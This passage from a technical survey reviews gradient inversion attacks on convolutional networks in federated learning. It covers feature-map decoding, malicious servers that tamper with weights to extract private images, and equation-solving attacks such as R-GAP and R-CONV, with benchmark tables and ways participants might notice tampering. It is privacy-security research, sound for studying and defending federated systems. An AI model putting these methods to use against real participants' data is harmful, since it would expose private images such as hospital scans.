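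If a filter is slightly smaller than the input, the division would often still return a recognisable image. A 31×31 filter fits at four positions on a 32×32 image, and each patch contains most of the picture. The division returns a blend of these four patches, which are offset from each other by at most one pixel in each direction. A 1×1 filter on a colour image of the same size has only three weights, so the division returns a single colour, a weighted average over all 1,024 pixels.

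Pooling can have the same effect as a large filter. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each group, so the other values have zero error signals. With groups of four, at most 225 of a filter's 900 positions contribute to its gradient, and if the pooling covers the whole feature map, at most one position does.

Some text classifiers work this way. For one set of student essays and reviews, Melis and colleagues used a network that converts each word into a list of 320 numbers and then applies filters that cover three, four or five consecutive words. There are 100 filters of each size, each followed by ReLU and max pooling over practically the whole text. If a participant trains this network on a single review, a filter that covers three words has a nonzero error signal at no more than one position. When there is such a position, the division returns the 960 numbers for the three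 words there. The server has the table that converts words into numbers, so it can look up the words.

Melis and colleagues used a simpler leak, in which the nonzero gradients of the conversion table show which words occur in a batch. This leak does not reveal the order of the words, and Zhu and colleagues called it "shallow" because the original sentence is hard to infer from it. Melis and colleagues did not try dividing the filter gradients, which would add short runs of words in the right order. But the batches in the experiment had 12 texts, so for most filters the division would have produced a blend of several runs, one from each text that activated the filter.

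This case also shows that dimension mismatch does not fully explain the failure. The filter has 960 weights and a 300-word text has 96,000 input values, yet the division returns a true excerpt of the text. Whether the division recovers a true excerpt depends on how many positions have nonzero error signals.

### The unknown error signals

Every count so far assumed that the server knows the error signals. That is a mild assumption for a fully connected layer and a single example, but a convolutional layer has one error signal for each output value, as *GradOrth* (2023) explains in describing the backward pass. The small network's first layer has 32 × 900 = 28,800 error signals, and its bias gradients give only 32 sums of them.

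If the server doesn't know the error signals, far more inputs fit the gradient. In the one-dimensional example, the input (0, 1, 0, 0) does not resemble x, and with error signals 1, −1 and 2 it would give weight gradients of −1 and 1. But with error signals 8, −1 and −5, it gives the observed weight gradients of −1 and 8 and the observed bias gradient of 8 − 1 − 5 = 2. Almost any other list of four numbers would also fit, because the server can choose three error signals to satisfy three equations.

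The error signals are much less constrained in a real first layer. Each 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weight gradients and one bias gradient, which give 28 equations for 900 error signals. ReLU forces the error signal to zero wherever the filter is inactive, but a filter usually has far more than 28 active positions. The first convolutional layer's gradient alone therefore rules out almost no image, because almost any photograph can reproduce it exactly with suitable error signals.

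VGG-16's last convolutional layer has more than enough weights to determine its input, but the server still does not receive the layer's 512 × 196 = 100,352 error signals. Low-rank separation needs no error signals, and it looks more promising in this layer than in the first because the 196 patches of one image are fewer than both the 512 filters and the 4,608 weights in each filter. But the best result for fully connected layers suggests that 196 is still too many. With 1,000 neurons, the improved version of *SPEAR* recovered no batches of 150 examples.

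The layers behind the convolution constrain the error signals, however, and the server knows those layers' weights. Zhu and Blaschko observe that the coefficients in a layer's gradient constraints follow entirely from the reconstruction of the next layer. A server that wants to use a convolutional layer's gradient must therefore start at the end of the network, where most classifiers have at least one fully connected layer.

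## What a fully connected layer behind the convolutions reveals

A fully connected layer behind the convolutions receives the last feature map as a list of values. The division method works there as it does in the first layer of an MLP. If a participant trains on one example with one plain gradient step, the server can recover the whole feature map.

In the one-dimensional example with the filter (1, 1), the output neuron's error signal was 1 and its weight gradients were (3, 2, 3) for the input x = (1, 2, 0, 3). If that neuron has a bias, dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient returns the feature map (3, 2, 3). For x′ = (0, 3, 1, 3), the division would return (3, 4, 4), so the server can tell the two inputs apart even though their gradients in the convolutional layer are identical.

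The server still has to recover the input from the feature map. The map gives three sums, x₁ + x₂ = 3, x₂ + x₃ = 2 and x₃ + x₄ = 3, which both x and (2, 1, 1, 2) satisfy. The convolutional layer's gradient rules out (2, 1, 1, 2), which would give w₁ a gradient of 3 instead of −1. Exact methods combine the feature map and the gradient in this way. The attacks below instead choose among the possible inputs using knowledge of what images look like, or avoid the ambiguity by altering the network.

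### What the feature map keeps and loses

The table shows how many values reach the first fully connected layer in four networks.

| Network | Values in the image | Values in the last feature map |
|---|---|---|
| Enthoven and Al-Ars, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 15 × 15 × 32 = 7,200 |
| Gong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 32 × 32 × 24 = 24,576 |
| VGG-16 | 150,528 | 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 |
| ResNet-18 | 150,528 | 512 |

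The two small networks expand the image because each filter adds a channel. Of the two large networks, VGG-16 shrinks the image to a sixth of its size and ResNet-18 shrinks it to less than 1%.

After max pooling over groups of four, the server learns each group's largest value exactly, but not which of the four positions it came from. Average pooling keeps only the sum of the four values. ReLU also discards the size of every negative filter output.

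A stride of two, which moves the filter two pixels at a time, produces about a quarter as many outputs as a stride of one. The layer need not lose information if it has enough filters. ResNet's first layer has a stride of two, but its 64 filters still produce 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 values from an image of 150,528 values.

Of these operations, global averaging discards the most information. It replaces each channel's grid with its mean, so the fully connected layer in ResNet-18 receives 512 numbers that measure how strongly each pattern occurs in the image, but not where. Any rearrangement of the positions in the last feature map gives the same 512 numbers.

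### Decoding the map with a trained network

Enthoven and Al-Ars attacked a network with one convolutional layer of 32 filters, max pooling over groups of four, and fully connected layers of 128, 64 and 10 neurons. For each of the 128 neurons, the division returns a feature map with 32 channels. Each channel is a filtered, shrunken version of the image, and for handwritten digits many are legible without further processing.

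A second network, called a decoder, reconstructs the full image from its feature map. The server has the participant's filters, so it can run its own images through them to produce as many training pairs of image and feature map as it needs. In the experiments, the decoder was trained on the first 6,000 test images of each dataset, which took at most ten minutes, and the private images came from the other 4,000. When the participant trained on a single image, the decoded digits were slightly noisy and the CIFAR-10 photographs slightly blurred, but both showed nearly everything in the original.

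When an update comes from several images, each neuron returns a mixture of their feature maps, and the decoder processes every mixture. Some neurons respond to only one image, as in an MLP. For ten CIFAR-10 images, the researchers displayed 120 decoded pictures, and nearly all of the ten originals could be identified among them.

They also counted an image as recovered if a decoded picture had a correlation of at least 0.98 with it, the same threshold as for their MLP. On average, they recovered more than 13 of 20 CIFAR-10 images. The number recovered was much lower overall than for the MLP, and it fell faster as the dataset grew. They attribute this partly to the decoder and partly to pooling.

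The result depends on the server having images similar to the private ones. The decoder's training images came from the same collection as the private images, but to reconstruct a hospital's scans, a server would need thousands of similar scans. The network also had only one convolutional layer, and Enthoven and Al-Ars expect that additional layers would make the feature maps less revealing.

### Recovering feature vectors from a deep network

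Kariyappa and colleagues attacked VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, without any such collection of images. They used a version already trained on ImageNet. Their attack first separates the mixed feature maps, treated as vectors of 25,088 values, and then searches for an image that fits each vector.

The separation step adapts the Cocktail Party Attack, which treats the mixed gradients as a blind source separation problem. The original attack favours smooth results, which suits images but not feature vectors. The adapted version instead relies on ReLU outputs being non-negative and often zero. Because the method may return a vector with its sign reversed, the penalty on negative values applies only to vectors that also contain positive ones. Most of the recovered vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the true ones, though the match was slightly worse for larger batches.

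In the second step, feature inversion, the server adjusts a candidate image until the convolutional layers turn it into a vector with the right direction. A smoothness penalty steers the search towards natural-looking pictures. The server can also require the image's gradient to match the observed one. The table gives the average LPIPS (lower is better) for ImageNet photographs.

| Batch size | 32 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
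|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching alone | 0.536 | 0.594 | 0.652 | out of memory |
| Separation, then feature inversion | 0.483 | 0.493 | 0.495 | 0.509 |
| Both combined | 0.392 | 0.430 | 0.469 | out of memory |

The middle row barely changes between 32 and 1,024 images, so the separation step does not seem to limit quality. Most of the error probably arises in the step from feature vector to image. An LPIPS near 0.5 is modest, since the same group's attack on an MLP scored 0.217 for 64 smaller photographs. The attack's advantage is more in scale than in quality. Gradient matching ran out of memory on an eight-GPU machine at more than 256 images, whereas the size of the separation problem does not depend on image size.

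The separation can handle a batch of 1,024 because VGG-16 has 4,096 neurons in its first fully connected layer. Networks like ResNet-18 are harder targets because their only fully connected layer is the output layer, which has one neuron per class. Kariyappa and colleagues also expect feature inversion to work less well when the feature vector is short, though they say an attacker who knows what kind of data to expect could overcome this.

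Bouros and Liavas tried to improve the separation step. They treated the fully connected part of VGG-16 as a separate network and searched for feature vectors that reproduce its gradients, with the same subspace constraints as in their MLP tests. The table compares the Cocktail Party Attack with their strict linear version, which allows only vectors inside the linear subspace. The scores are cosine similarities between the recovered and true vectors, so 1 means the same direction, 0.92 an angle of about 23 degrees, and 0.61 about 52 degrees.

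| Batch size | Cocktail Party | Strict linear, labels unknown | Strict linear, labels known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.948 | 0.922 | 0.998 |
| 64 | 0.922 | 0.791 | 0.991 |
| 256 | 0.919 | 0.614 | 0.957 |

Without the labels, the new method performs worse than the older Cocktail Party Attack, and the gap widens with the batch size. The new method has to search for the labels and the vectors at the same time, while the Cocktail Party Attack does not use labels. When the labels are known, the new method performs better at every batch size. Bouros and Liavas acknowledge that knowing the labels may be unrealistic, although an attacker can sometimes infer them.

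Searching for more vectors than the batch contained often helped, as it did with the MLP. A search for 32 vectors in a batch of 16 raised the strict linear score to 0.999 without labels, compared with 0.975 for the Cocktail Party Attack. The Cocktail Party Attack still scored higher on batches of 64 or more images.

### Filters that pass the image through

A malicious server can make the feature map equal to the image, so it does not have to work back from one to the other. Boenisch and colleagues did this by choosing the filters' weights. If a filter has a weight of 1 at its centre for the red channel and zeros everywhere else, its output is the red channel. Three such filters per layer, one for each colour channel, pass the image unchanged to the first fully connected layer, where dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient returns pixels. ReLU leaves these values unchanged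 because the method assumes that pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

The server still receives mixtures of images when the batch has several. Boenisch and colleagues therefore also altered the weights of the fully connected layer, so that the negative weights slightly outweigh the positive ones. Most images then leave most neurons inactive, and a neuron that responds often responds to only one image. With ImageNet, 1,000 neurons and batches of 100, the share of active neurons that isolated an image rose from 4.4% with ordinary random weights to 51.4% with the altered ones. The server recovered 45.7% of the ImageNet images and 54.0% of the CIFAR-10 images without error. These rates are about twice what a passive server gets from an MLP.

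The recovery is exact only if the fully connected layer receives at least as many values as the image contains. In tests on a seven-layer VGG network and a 20-layer ResNet, pooling shrank the image before it reached that layer, so the server recovered smaller copies. The ResNet needed fewer changes because its skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, already carry the image forward.

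Local training also weakens the attack on convolutional networks. The participant's first update makes the zeros in the filters slightly nonzero, so neighbouring pixels begin to mix. For CIFAR-10, the distance between original and recovered images grew from 0.00004 after one epoch to 0.92 after five. For ImageNet, it grew from 0.001 after one epoch to 139 after two.

### An inserted layer that sorts the images

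Fowl and colleagues added a fully connected layer in front of the network. All its neurons have the same weights, so they measure the same property of an image, such as its average brightness. Only their biases differ, and each bias sets the value of that property above which the neuron becomes active.

Suppose three neurons have thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and a batch contains images with brightness 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7. All three images activate the first neuron, the two brighter ones activate the second, and only the brightest activates the third. The third neuron's gradients therefore give the brightest image directly. Subtracting them from the second neuron's gradients leaves only the middle image, and subtracting the second's from the first's leaves the darkest. For the subtraction to work, an image must have the same error signal at every neuron it activates. The server ensures this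 by giving all the neurons the same outgoing weights.

An image is recoverable if no other image in the batch has a brightness between the same two thresholds. The server therefore spaces the thresholds so that each interval, or bin, should receive an equal share of images. This requires only a rough idea of how brightness varies, and 0.1% of ImageNet was enough for a close estimate. With 128 bins in front of a ResNet-18 and a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs, the average PSNR was 75.75 decibels. Of the photographs, 65.6% were identifiable, meaning that the reconstruction was closer to its original than to any other validation image of the same class. Geiping and colleagues' search method reached 6.25% on the same task with an unaltered network.

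This agrees with simple probability. If 64 images fall independently into 128 equally likely bins, each image has a (127/128)⁶³ chance of being alone in its bin, which is 61%. The paper's formula gives only about 45%. It underestimates the chance for independent images because it treats every pattern of full and empty bins as equally likely.

Large batches offer little protection against a server that needs only one image. Fowl and colleagues merged the bins into two, one so narrow that it would usually catch at most one image. They recovered a photograph of a minibus from an update that averaged 16,384 images, with a PSNR of 161 decibels, which is as exact as the number format allows. They estimate that a server that chooses the width of the narrow bin well can expect to recover one image from every four batches, whatever the batch size.

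They also placed the fully connected layer deeper in the ResNet-18 and altered the earlier layers to pass the image through. The strides and pooling remained, so the image reached the layer at 56×56 when the layer sat before the first block and at 7×7 when it sat before the final averaging. Images recovered from the later positions still revealed private content when enlarged. The demonstration used only three channels, and the others could carry neighbouring pixels to preserve more detail.

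Boenisch and colleagues found that the sorting layer needed only about 150 neurons for ImageNet, 200 for CIFAR-10 and 400 for MNIST to match the recovery rates of their own method with 1,000 neurons. However, the sorting layer's identical rows of weights are easier to spot than the slight imbalance between positive and negative weights in their method.

### Recovering images without changing the architecture

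Inserting a layer changes the architecture, which participants usually agree on in advance. Gong and colleagues assume that participants would reject or detect such a change, so the server in their attack, ARES, may alter only weights and biases. ARES also addresses a weakness of pass-through filters. When pixel values are centred on zero, about half are negative, and ReLU sets them all to zero.

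The server gives the first convolutional layer random filters and sets the later ones to pass their input through. Each random filter outputs a different weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, so when one filter outputs zero, the pixels it covers can still contribute to the positive outputs of others. The server gives the existing fully connected layer identical rows of weights and staggered biases, which sorts the images by how many neurons each one activates. It then computes each image's feature map from that layer's gradients by subtraction and division.

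The attack then has to find the image behind each map. Gong and colleagues approximate ReLU as multiplication by a constant plus some noise, which gives a set of noisy linear equations. Many images roughly satisfy these equations. To choose among them, Gong and colleagues use the fact that most of the coefficients are close to zero when one writes a photograph as a sum of wave patterns, as the JPEG format does. The Lasso, a standard method, finds coefficients that fit the equations while keeping the sum of their absolute values small, which favours solutions with many zeros.

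The test network has convolutional layers of 12 and 24 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons and the output layer. Gong and colleagues ran the two older attacks on the network's existing fully connected layer, behind pass-through filters, so that the comparison followed the same rules. The table shows the average PSNR in decibels.

| Images | Batch size | Boenisch and colleagues | Fowl and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
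|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 13.6 | 17.4 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 37.1 |
| ImageNet | 32 | 12.9 | 16.6 | 104.9 |
| ImageNet | 256 | 12.6 | 14.9 | 41.6 |
| Skin lesions | 32 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 120.9 |
| Skin lesions | 256 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 37.7 |

Fowl and colleagues' method isolated about as many images as the new method, but Boenisch and colleagues' method isolated only about a seventh as many. Both also lose quality because ReLU has erased the negative pixel values. Fowl and colleagues' layer reached a PSNR of 75.75 decibels in its original position at the front of a network. The averages at batch size 256 can be misleading. Fowl and colleagues point out that averaging PSNR over images favours successful reconstructions, because the score has no upper limit. An average of 40 decibels may therefore combine near-perfect copies with failures.

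The network's design makes the inversion fairly easy. Twelve random filters produce 12 outputs at each pixel position, and ReLU sets about half of them to zero. That leaves roughly six equations for the three unknown colour values at each position, so the server may hardly need to assume that photographs are compressible. Gong and colleagues list no pooling layers in this network. Most image classifiers use pooling, which would remove most of the outputs and hide the positions of the rest.

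Their theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the reported figure of at least 54 decibels suggests. They derive that figure from a limit of about 0.25 on the mean squared error. The conversion is correct for pixel values from 0 to 255, but the method assumes normalised inputs with a variance of 1. On that scale, the limit allows a root-mean-square error of about half a standard deviation per pixel. The measured results are far better than this bound, so it is a poor guide to how well the method recovers typical photographs.

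Gong and colleagues also compared ARES with Scale-MIA, an attack that sorts feature maps in a similar way but decodes them with a trained network, as Enthoven and Al-Ars did. On CIFAR-10, Scale-MIA's images scored 27 to 29 decibels for batches of 32 to 256. ARES scored 85 decibels for batches of up to 128 images and 37 for batches of 256. Unlike Scale-MIA, it needs no collection of similar images.

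### How participants might notice

All three attacks require a server that tampers with the model. This is a stronger assumption than the honest-but-curious server in the work of Enthoven and Al-Ars, Kariyappa and colleagues, and Bouros and Liavas. Fowl and colleagues argue that the stronger assumption is realistic where a company lets outside organisations train models through its federated system. These organisations choose the architecture and weights but cannot change the software on people's phones, so tampering with the model may be their only way to get the data.

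An inserted layer is the easiest change to notice. With 128 neurons and photographs of 150,528 values each, it has 19 million weights, more than the roughly 12 million in all of ResNet-18. The version with two neurons is much less conspicuous. A participant could also check the rank of each layer's weight matrix, since identical rows give a rank of 1. Fowl and colleagues doubt that this would stop a determined server, which could randomise a few entries or add ordinary rows. The server could also send normal weights for many rounds before sending the altered ones.

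Anyone who inspects the model can easily recognise filters that contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The fully connected weights altered by Boenisch and colleagues are harder to spot. For ImageNet, they scaled the positive weights down by only 1%, which leaves the weights almost indistinguishable from ordinary random ones. A participant who compares the model with the version from an earlier round cannot tell whether tampering or other participants' data caused the difference.

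Low accuracy is another clue that the server has altered the model. After the first few rounds, the shared model should already do fairly well on a participant's data, and a model with filters rewritten to copy pixels would not. However, federated training does not always improve accuracy for participants with unusual data, so Boenisch and colleagues do not consider this a reliable test. The server can also send the altered model to a few participants in a few rounds and train normally with everyone else. A hospital that joins every round could notice a sudden loss of accuracy, but a phone that takes part only once has no earlier round to compare with.

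## Working back through convolutional layers by solving linear equations

In the one-dimensional example, a filter of width 2 read x = (1, 2, 0, 3) with error signals 1, −1 and 2. Its weight gradients gave two equations for four unknown values, so many inputs fitted them. A second filter adds two more equations. If its error signals are 2, 1 and 0, its weight gradients are 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4. A server that knows both filters' error signals therefore has

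x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ = −1

x₂ − x₃ + 2x₄ = 8

2x₁ + x₂ = 4

2x₂ + x₃ = 4

The last two equations give x₂ = 4 − 2x₁ and x₃ = 4x₁ − 4. Putting these into the first gives 11x₁ − 12 = −1, so x₁ = 1. Then x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 0, and the second equation gives x₄ = 3, so the server has recovered the input exactly.

The attacks below find the error signals by working back from the end of the network.

### Equations from a layer's outputs

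The first filter has weights (1, 1) as before, the second has weights (3, −1), and neither has a bias. The second filter's weighted sums are 1, 6 and −3, which ReLU turns into 1, 6 and 0. An output neuron with a bias receives all six outputs from the two filters. Dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers these outputs as (3, 2, 3, 1, 6, 0).

Each of these positive outputs gives another linear equation on x. For example, the first filter's first output gives x₁ + x₂ = 3. Zhu and Blaschko call these equations weight constraints because their coefficients are the filter's weights. The zero output gives only an inequality, because the server knows only that the weighted sum was not positive.

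With both kinds of equation, the first filter alone determines the input:

| Source of the equation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Second output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Third output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient of w₁ | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Gradient of w₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 8 |

The outputs narrow the input to the form (t, 3 − t, t − 1, 4 − t), and the gradient of w₁ then gives t = 1. In general, each known output value of a layer gives one weight constraint, and the layer's gradients give further constraints.

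Qian and colleagues tested how many filters a convolutional layer needs for an attacker to recover its input from its outputs alone. If the layer turns an image of width d with C channels into feature maps of width d′, it needs at least (d ÷ d′)² × C filters to have at least as many outputs as input values. Their 5×5 filters with a stride of 2 halve the width, so a colour image requires at least 4 × 3 = 12 filters. The server first computed the layer's outputs by division, then searched for an image that produces them.

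| Filters | Average error per pixel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.00019 |

The error falls about 200-fold between 11 and 12 filters. It is already small at 11, so an architecture that narrowly fails the condition offers little protection.

### R-GAP, from the last layer to the image

Zhu and Blaschko's attack, R-GAP (recursive gradient attack on privacy), solves both kinds of equation at every layer. They describe it for a network that trains on one image and sorts images into two classes, labelled 1 and −1. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the network's final score multiplied by the label, so μ is positive if the classification is correct.

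1. The server multiplies each weight of the last layer by its gradient and adds up the products. The total is −μ ÷ (1 + e^μ), which the server solves for μ.
2. The size of the last layer's error signal is 1 ÷ (1 + e^μ). If the layer's inputs cannot be negative, the sign of the gradients reveals the label and thus the sign of the error signal. Dividing the weight gradients by the error signal gives the layer's input.
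3. This input is the output of the preceding layer. The server undoes the activation function to get that layer's weighted sums, and notes the function's slope at each of them. Multiplying the later layer's weights by its error signals, and the results by these slopes, gives the preceding layer's error signals.
4. The server stacks the weight constraints and gradient constraints in one system and solves it with a pseudoinverse. This standard tool returns the values that fit the equations best, and the smallest such values if several sets fit equally well.
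5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it reaches the image.

Step 1 can give two answers for μ. For example, a total of −0.189 fits both μ = 0.5 and μ = 2.51. In a network without biases that uses ReLU or leaky ReLU, there are inputs that produce each answer, because multiplying all pixels by a positive constant multiplies every layer's output by the same constant. If an image gives μ = 2.51, a copy at one fifth of its brightness gives μ = 0.5. The copy's inputs to each layer are one fifth as large, but its error signals are five times as large, so the two images have the same gradient for every weight.

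Zhu and Blaschko call the second input "twin data". It exposes the private image almost as well as the original does, because it differs only in brightness. It also hampers attacks that search for an image with a matching gradient, since the search can end at either input. A search that Zhu and Blaschko started near the twin converged to it. They argue that this partly explains why such searches depend so much on their starting point, particularly after some training. The twin's pixel values are tiny, so any noise from the search stands out. A single bias would remove the ambiguity, because its gradient is the error signal itself.

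### Predicting recovery by counting equations

Since R-GAP solves one system per layer, Zhu and Blaschko could predict from the architecture which networks leak. For each layer, their rank analysis index is

input values − weights − output values − virtual constraints.

A layer with a positive index has too few equations for complete recovery, while a layer with a negative index can be fully recovered if enough of its equations are independent. The layer with the highest index determines the risk for the whole network.

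Virtual constraints come from earlier layers with more outputs than inputs. In the example, two filters turn four input values into six weighted sums, so the sums cannot vary freely. If the first filter's sums are a₁, a₂ and a₃ and the second's are b₁, b₂ and b₃, then b₂ equals 3a₁ − a₂ − b₁, which is 9 − 2 − 1 = 6 here. Any candidate for the next layer's input must be consistent with this relation. R-GAP cannot use the relation because the activation function makes it nonlinear, but a search over images satisfies it automatically.

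Zhu and Blaschko compared the index with the error of gradient matching on CIFAR-10 for five untrained networks.

| Highest index | Mean squared error | Shortage of equations |
|---|---|---|
| −484 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ | None |
| −208 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | In a middle layer, made up by virtual constraints |
| 316 | 0.013 | Virtual constraints too few to make it up |
| 405 | 0.056 | Close to the image |
| 405 | 0.063 | Close to the image |

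They consider errors of around 10⁻⁴ barely visible. The index put the five networks in the right order, although five are too few to calibrate it. Ordering them by number of parameters would have been wrong, because the networks with an index of 405 had many more parameters than the first one. Extra equations in later layers cannot make up for missing equations near the image.

Skip connections can also supply missing equations. If a connection adds a block's input to its output two layers later, the server can reconstruct the input of the block's second layer, compute that layer's contribution to the output and subtract it. The remainder is the block's input, even if the layers in between are too narrow to preserve it. A connection over a single layer does not help the server. Because skip connections can expose inputs in this way, Zhu and Blaschko later tried cutting them as a defence.

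### How accurate R-GAP is

The main test used a six-layer convolutional network, CNN6, whose weight and gradient constraints suffice at every layer. A variant, CNN6-d, has only 20 filters in its second layer and depends on virtual constraints. Both networks were untrained. The table gives mean squared errors. The gradient matching method proposed by Zhu and colleagues was given the correct labels.

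| Network and images | R-GAP | Gradient matching | Cleaner image of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN6, CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.0069 |
| CNN6-d, CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| CNN6, MNIST | 0.00019 | 0.00042 | 0.00014 |
| CNN6-d, MNIST | 0.0090 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniform grey image has an error of at most 0.25, so R-GAP's error of 1.4 on CNN6-d is worse than guessing grey for every pixel. The last column shows a simple remedy, in which the attacker runs both methods, smooths each result slightly and keeps the one that changes less. Smoothing changes failed reconstructions more because they are full of isolated bright and dark pixels, so the attacker can recognise them without knowing the original.

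Even with enough equations, errors can accumulate from layer to layer. The condition number of a system of equations measures how much solving it can magnify an error in the data. Zhu and Blaschko computed it for LeNet, a small convolutional network, with two activation functions.

| LeNet with | Condition numbers, first to third layer | Gradient matching | R-GAP | Search started from R-GAP's result |
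|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 18,000; 6,100; 32 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Leaky ReLU | 1,200; 1,300; 14 | 0.052 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

With the sigmoid, a small error in the third layer can grow by a factor of thousands as R-GAP works back to the image. Starting a search from R-GAP's result reduced the error a hundredfold and took 8% of the usual number of iterations. With leaky ReLU, R-GAP was nearly exact, and the search made its result worse.

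### Counting equations or measuring their rank

A count can mislead because some equations repeat information from others. Suppose the filter (1, 1) moves two positions at a time over x = (1, 2, 0, 3) and has error signals 1 and −1. The server gets four equations for four unknowns:

x₁ + x₂ = 3, x₃ + x₄ = 3, x₁ − x₃ = 1, x₂ − x₄ = −1.

Adding the last two equations gives the same result as subtracting the second from the first, so only three are independent. The input (2, 1, 1, 2) also satisfies all four. It produces the same outputs and filter gradients, so every later layer's gradients are the same, and no method can tell the two inputs apart.

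This overlap occurs in every convolutional layer. For any filters A and B, which may be the same filter, multiplying A's weights by B's corresponding gradients and adding up the products gives the same total as multiplying A's weighted sums by B's error signals and adding those up. If the server knows all the outputs, a layer with F filters has F² redundant equations, one for each ordered pair of filters. The sum in the first step of R-GAP is an instance of this identity.

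Chen and Campbell avoid the problem by measuring the system's rank, the number of independent equations. Their 2021 attack, COPA (combined optimisation attack), sets up the same equations as R-GAP but finds the input by gradually reducing the total misfit. They can therefore restrict each solution to values the preceding activation function can produce, and include virtual constraints, which they call pull-back constraints.

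At each layer, their security metric subtracts the number of input values from the rank. It then adds up the differences, giving early layers more weight. A score of zero means no equations are missing. They tested networks with two convolutional layers and tanh activations. The table gives the number of missing equations, calculated from the layer sizes with the F² correction, and the errors in reconstructing a photograph of a truck.

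| Missing in first layer | Missing in second layer | Metric | COPA error | R-GAP error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |
| 1,470 | 1,050 | −1,995 | 0.192 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 4,533 | −2,267 | 0.051 | 0.048 |

With the second layer weighted by half, the calculated shortages add up to 1,470 + 525 = 1,995, which matches the published metric. Without the correction, the result would be 1,954.5.

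As an attack, COPA did no better than R-GAP here. Removing noise from its images helped on the two networks with missing equations, reducing the error of 0.192 to 0.074, but that was still higher than R-GAP's. The metric separates the fully exposed network from the others, but it ranks the last network as the safest even though COPA reconstructed its image better than the second network's. Chen and Campbell say this is because the last network's first layer loses nothing.

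In 2022, Chen and Campbell identified three sources of error in R-GAP. Mistakes carry over from later layers, the smallest solution need not be the right one, and some systems magnify small errors. They kept the linear equations but used gradient matching and a preference for smooth images to choose among the solutions at each layer. They dropped the virtual constraints, which had improved reconstructions very little and which they consider redundant when solving all layers jointly. On an untrained network, the results resembled R-GAP's but were smoother. On a pre-trained four-layer network, pure searches no longer gave recognisable images, while R-GAP and the combined method gave more recognisable ones.

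### R-CONV and the zeros of ReLU

ReLU weakens all the methods that rely on outputs. If it sets half of a layer's outputs to zero, the server loses half of the weight constraints but keeps all the gradient constraints. A zero output still shows that the slope is zero, and the server needs only the slope to compute the error signal.

R-CONV, the 2024 attack by Eltaras and colleagues, builds on this asymmetry. In the example, suppose the output neuron has weights (1, −1, 2) for the first filter's outputs and (2, 1, 5) for the second's, with an error signal of 1. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the six outputs are 1, −1, 2, 2, 1 and 5. The outputs were (3, 2, 3, 1, 6, 0), so the activation function's slope is 1 for the first five and 0 for the last. Multiplying the derivatives by these slopes gives error signals of 1, −1 and 2 for the first filter and 2, 1 and 0 for the second. These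 values gave the four equations at the start, and the server did not need the hidden weighted sum of −3 to find them.

The method works for any activation function whose slope can be calculated from its output. For an output v, the slope is v(1 − v) for a sigmoid and 1 − v² for tanh. GELU and SiLU, which many recent networks use, first fall slightly below zero and then rise, so two weighted sums with different slopes can give the same output. Eltaras and colleagues name this as a limitation.

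As the earlier count of equations showed, gradient constraints alone can determine a layer's input only if there are at least H × W ÷ K² filters, where H and W are the height and width of the input and each filter covers K×K values. A 3×3 grid with 2×2 filters needs 9 ÷ 4, so three filters. Numbering the grid row by row, each filter gives these four equations:

top left weight: δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + δ₃x₄ + δ₄x₅

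top right weight: δ₁x₂ + δ₂x₃ + δ₃x₅ + δ₄x₆

bottom left weight: δ₁x₄ + δ₂x₅ + δ₃x₇ + δ₄x₈

bottom right weight: δ₁x₅ + δ₂x₆ + δ₃x₈ + δ₄x₉

The paper misprints this, repeating the third output's label for the fourth and writing δ₁ instead of δ₄ in the gradient equations. In the accepted conference manuscript, Eltaras and colleagues corrected the output label but not the gradient equations.

Having enough filters is necessary but not always sufficient. In the running example, x₄ appears only in equations for the third position, where the second filter is inactive. If the first filter were also inactive there, no equation would contain x₄, and adding more filters could help only if at least one were active at that position.

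Eltaras and colleagues compared R-CONV with gradient matching on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, and with R-GAP on CIFAR-10, using an ordinary PC processor.

| Images | Method | Mean squared error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and MNIST | R-CONV | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100 and MNIST | Gradient matching | 0.093 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | R-CONV | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | R-GAP | 0.0056 | 232 |

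The errors are averages over the few images illustrated in the paper. They include results on ReLU networks, where gradient matching and R-GAP did badly. For part of the comparison, R-CONV ran on smaller versions of the networks, while the other methods ran on the originals. One of the smaller networks had three filters in its last convolutional layer instead of 128. Fewer filters provide fewer equations, which makes the attack harder in principle, but they also reduce the computation, so the run times are not directly comparable. Three 3×3 filters are enough to recover a feature map of up to 5×5.

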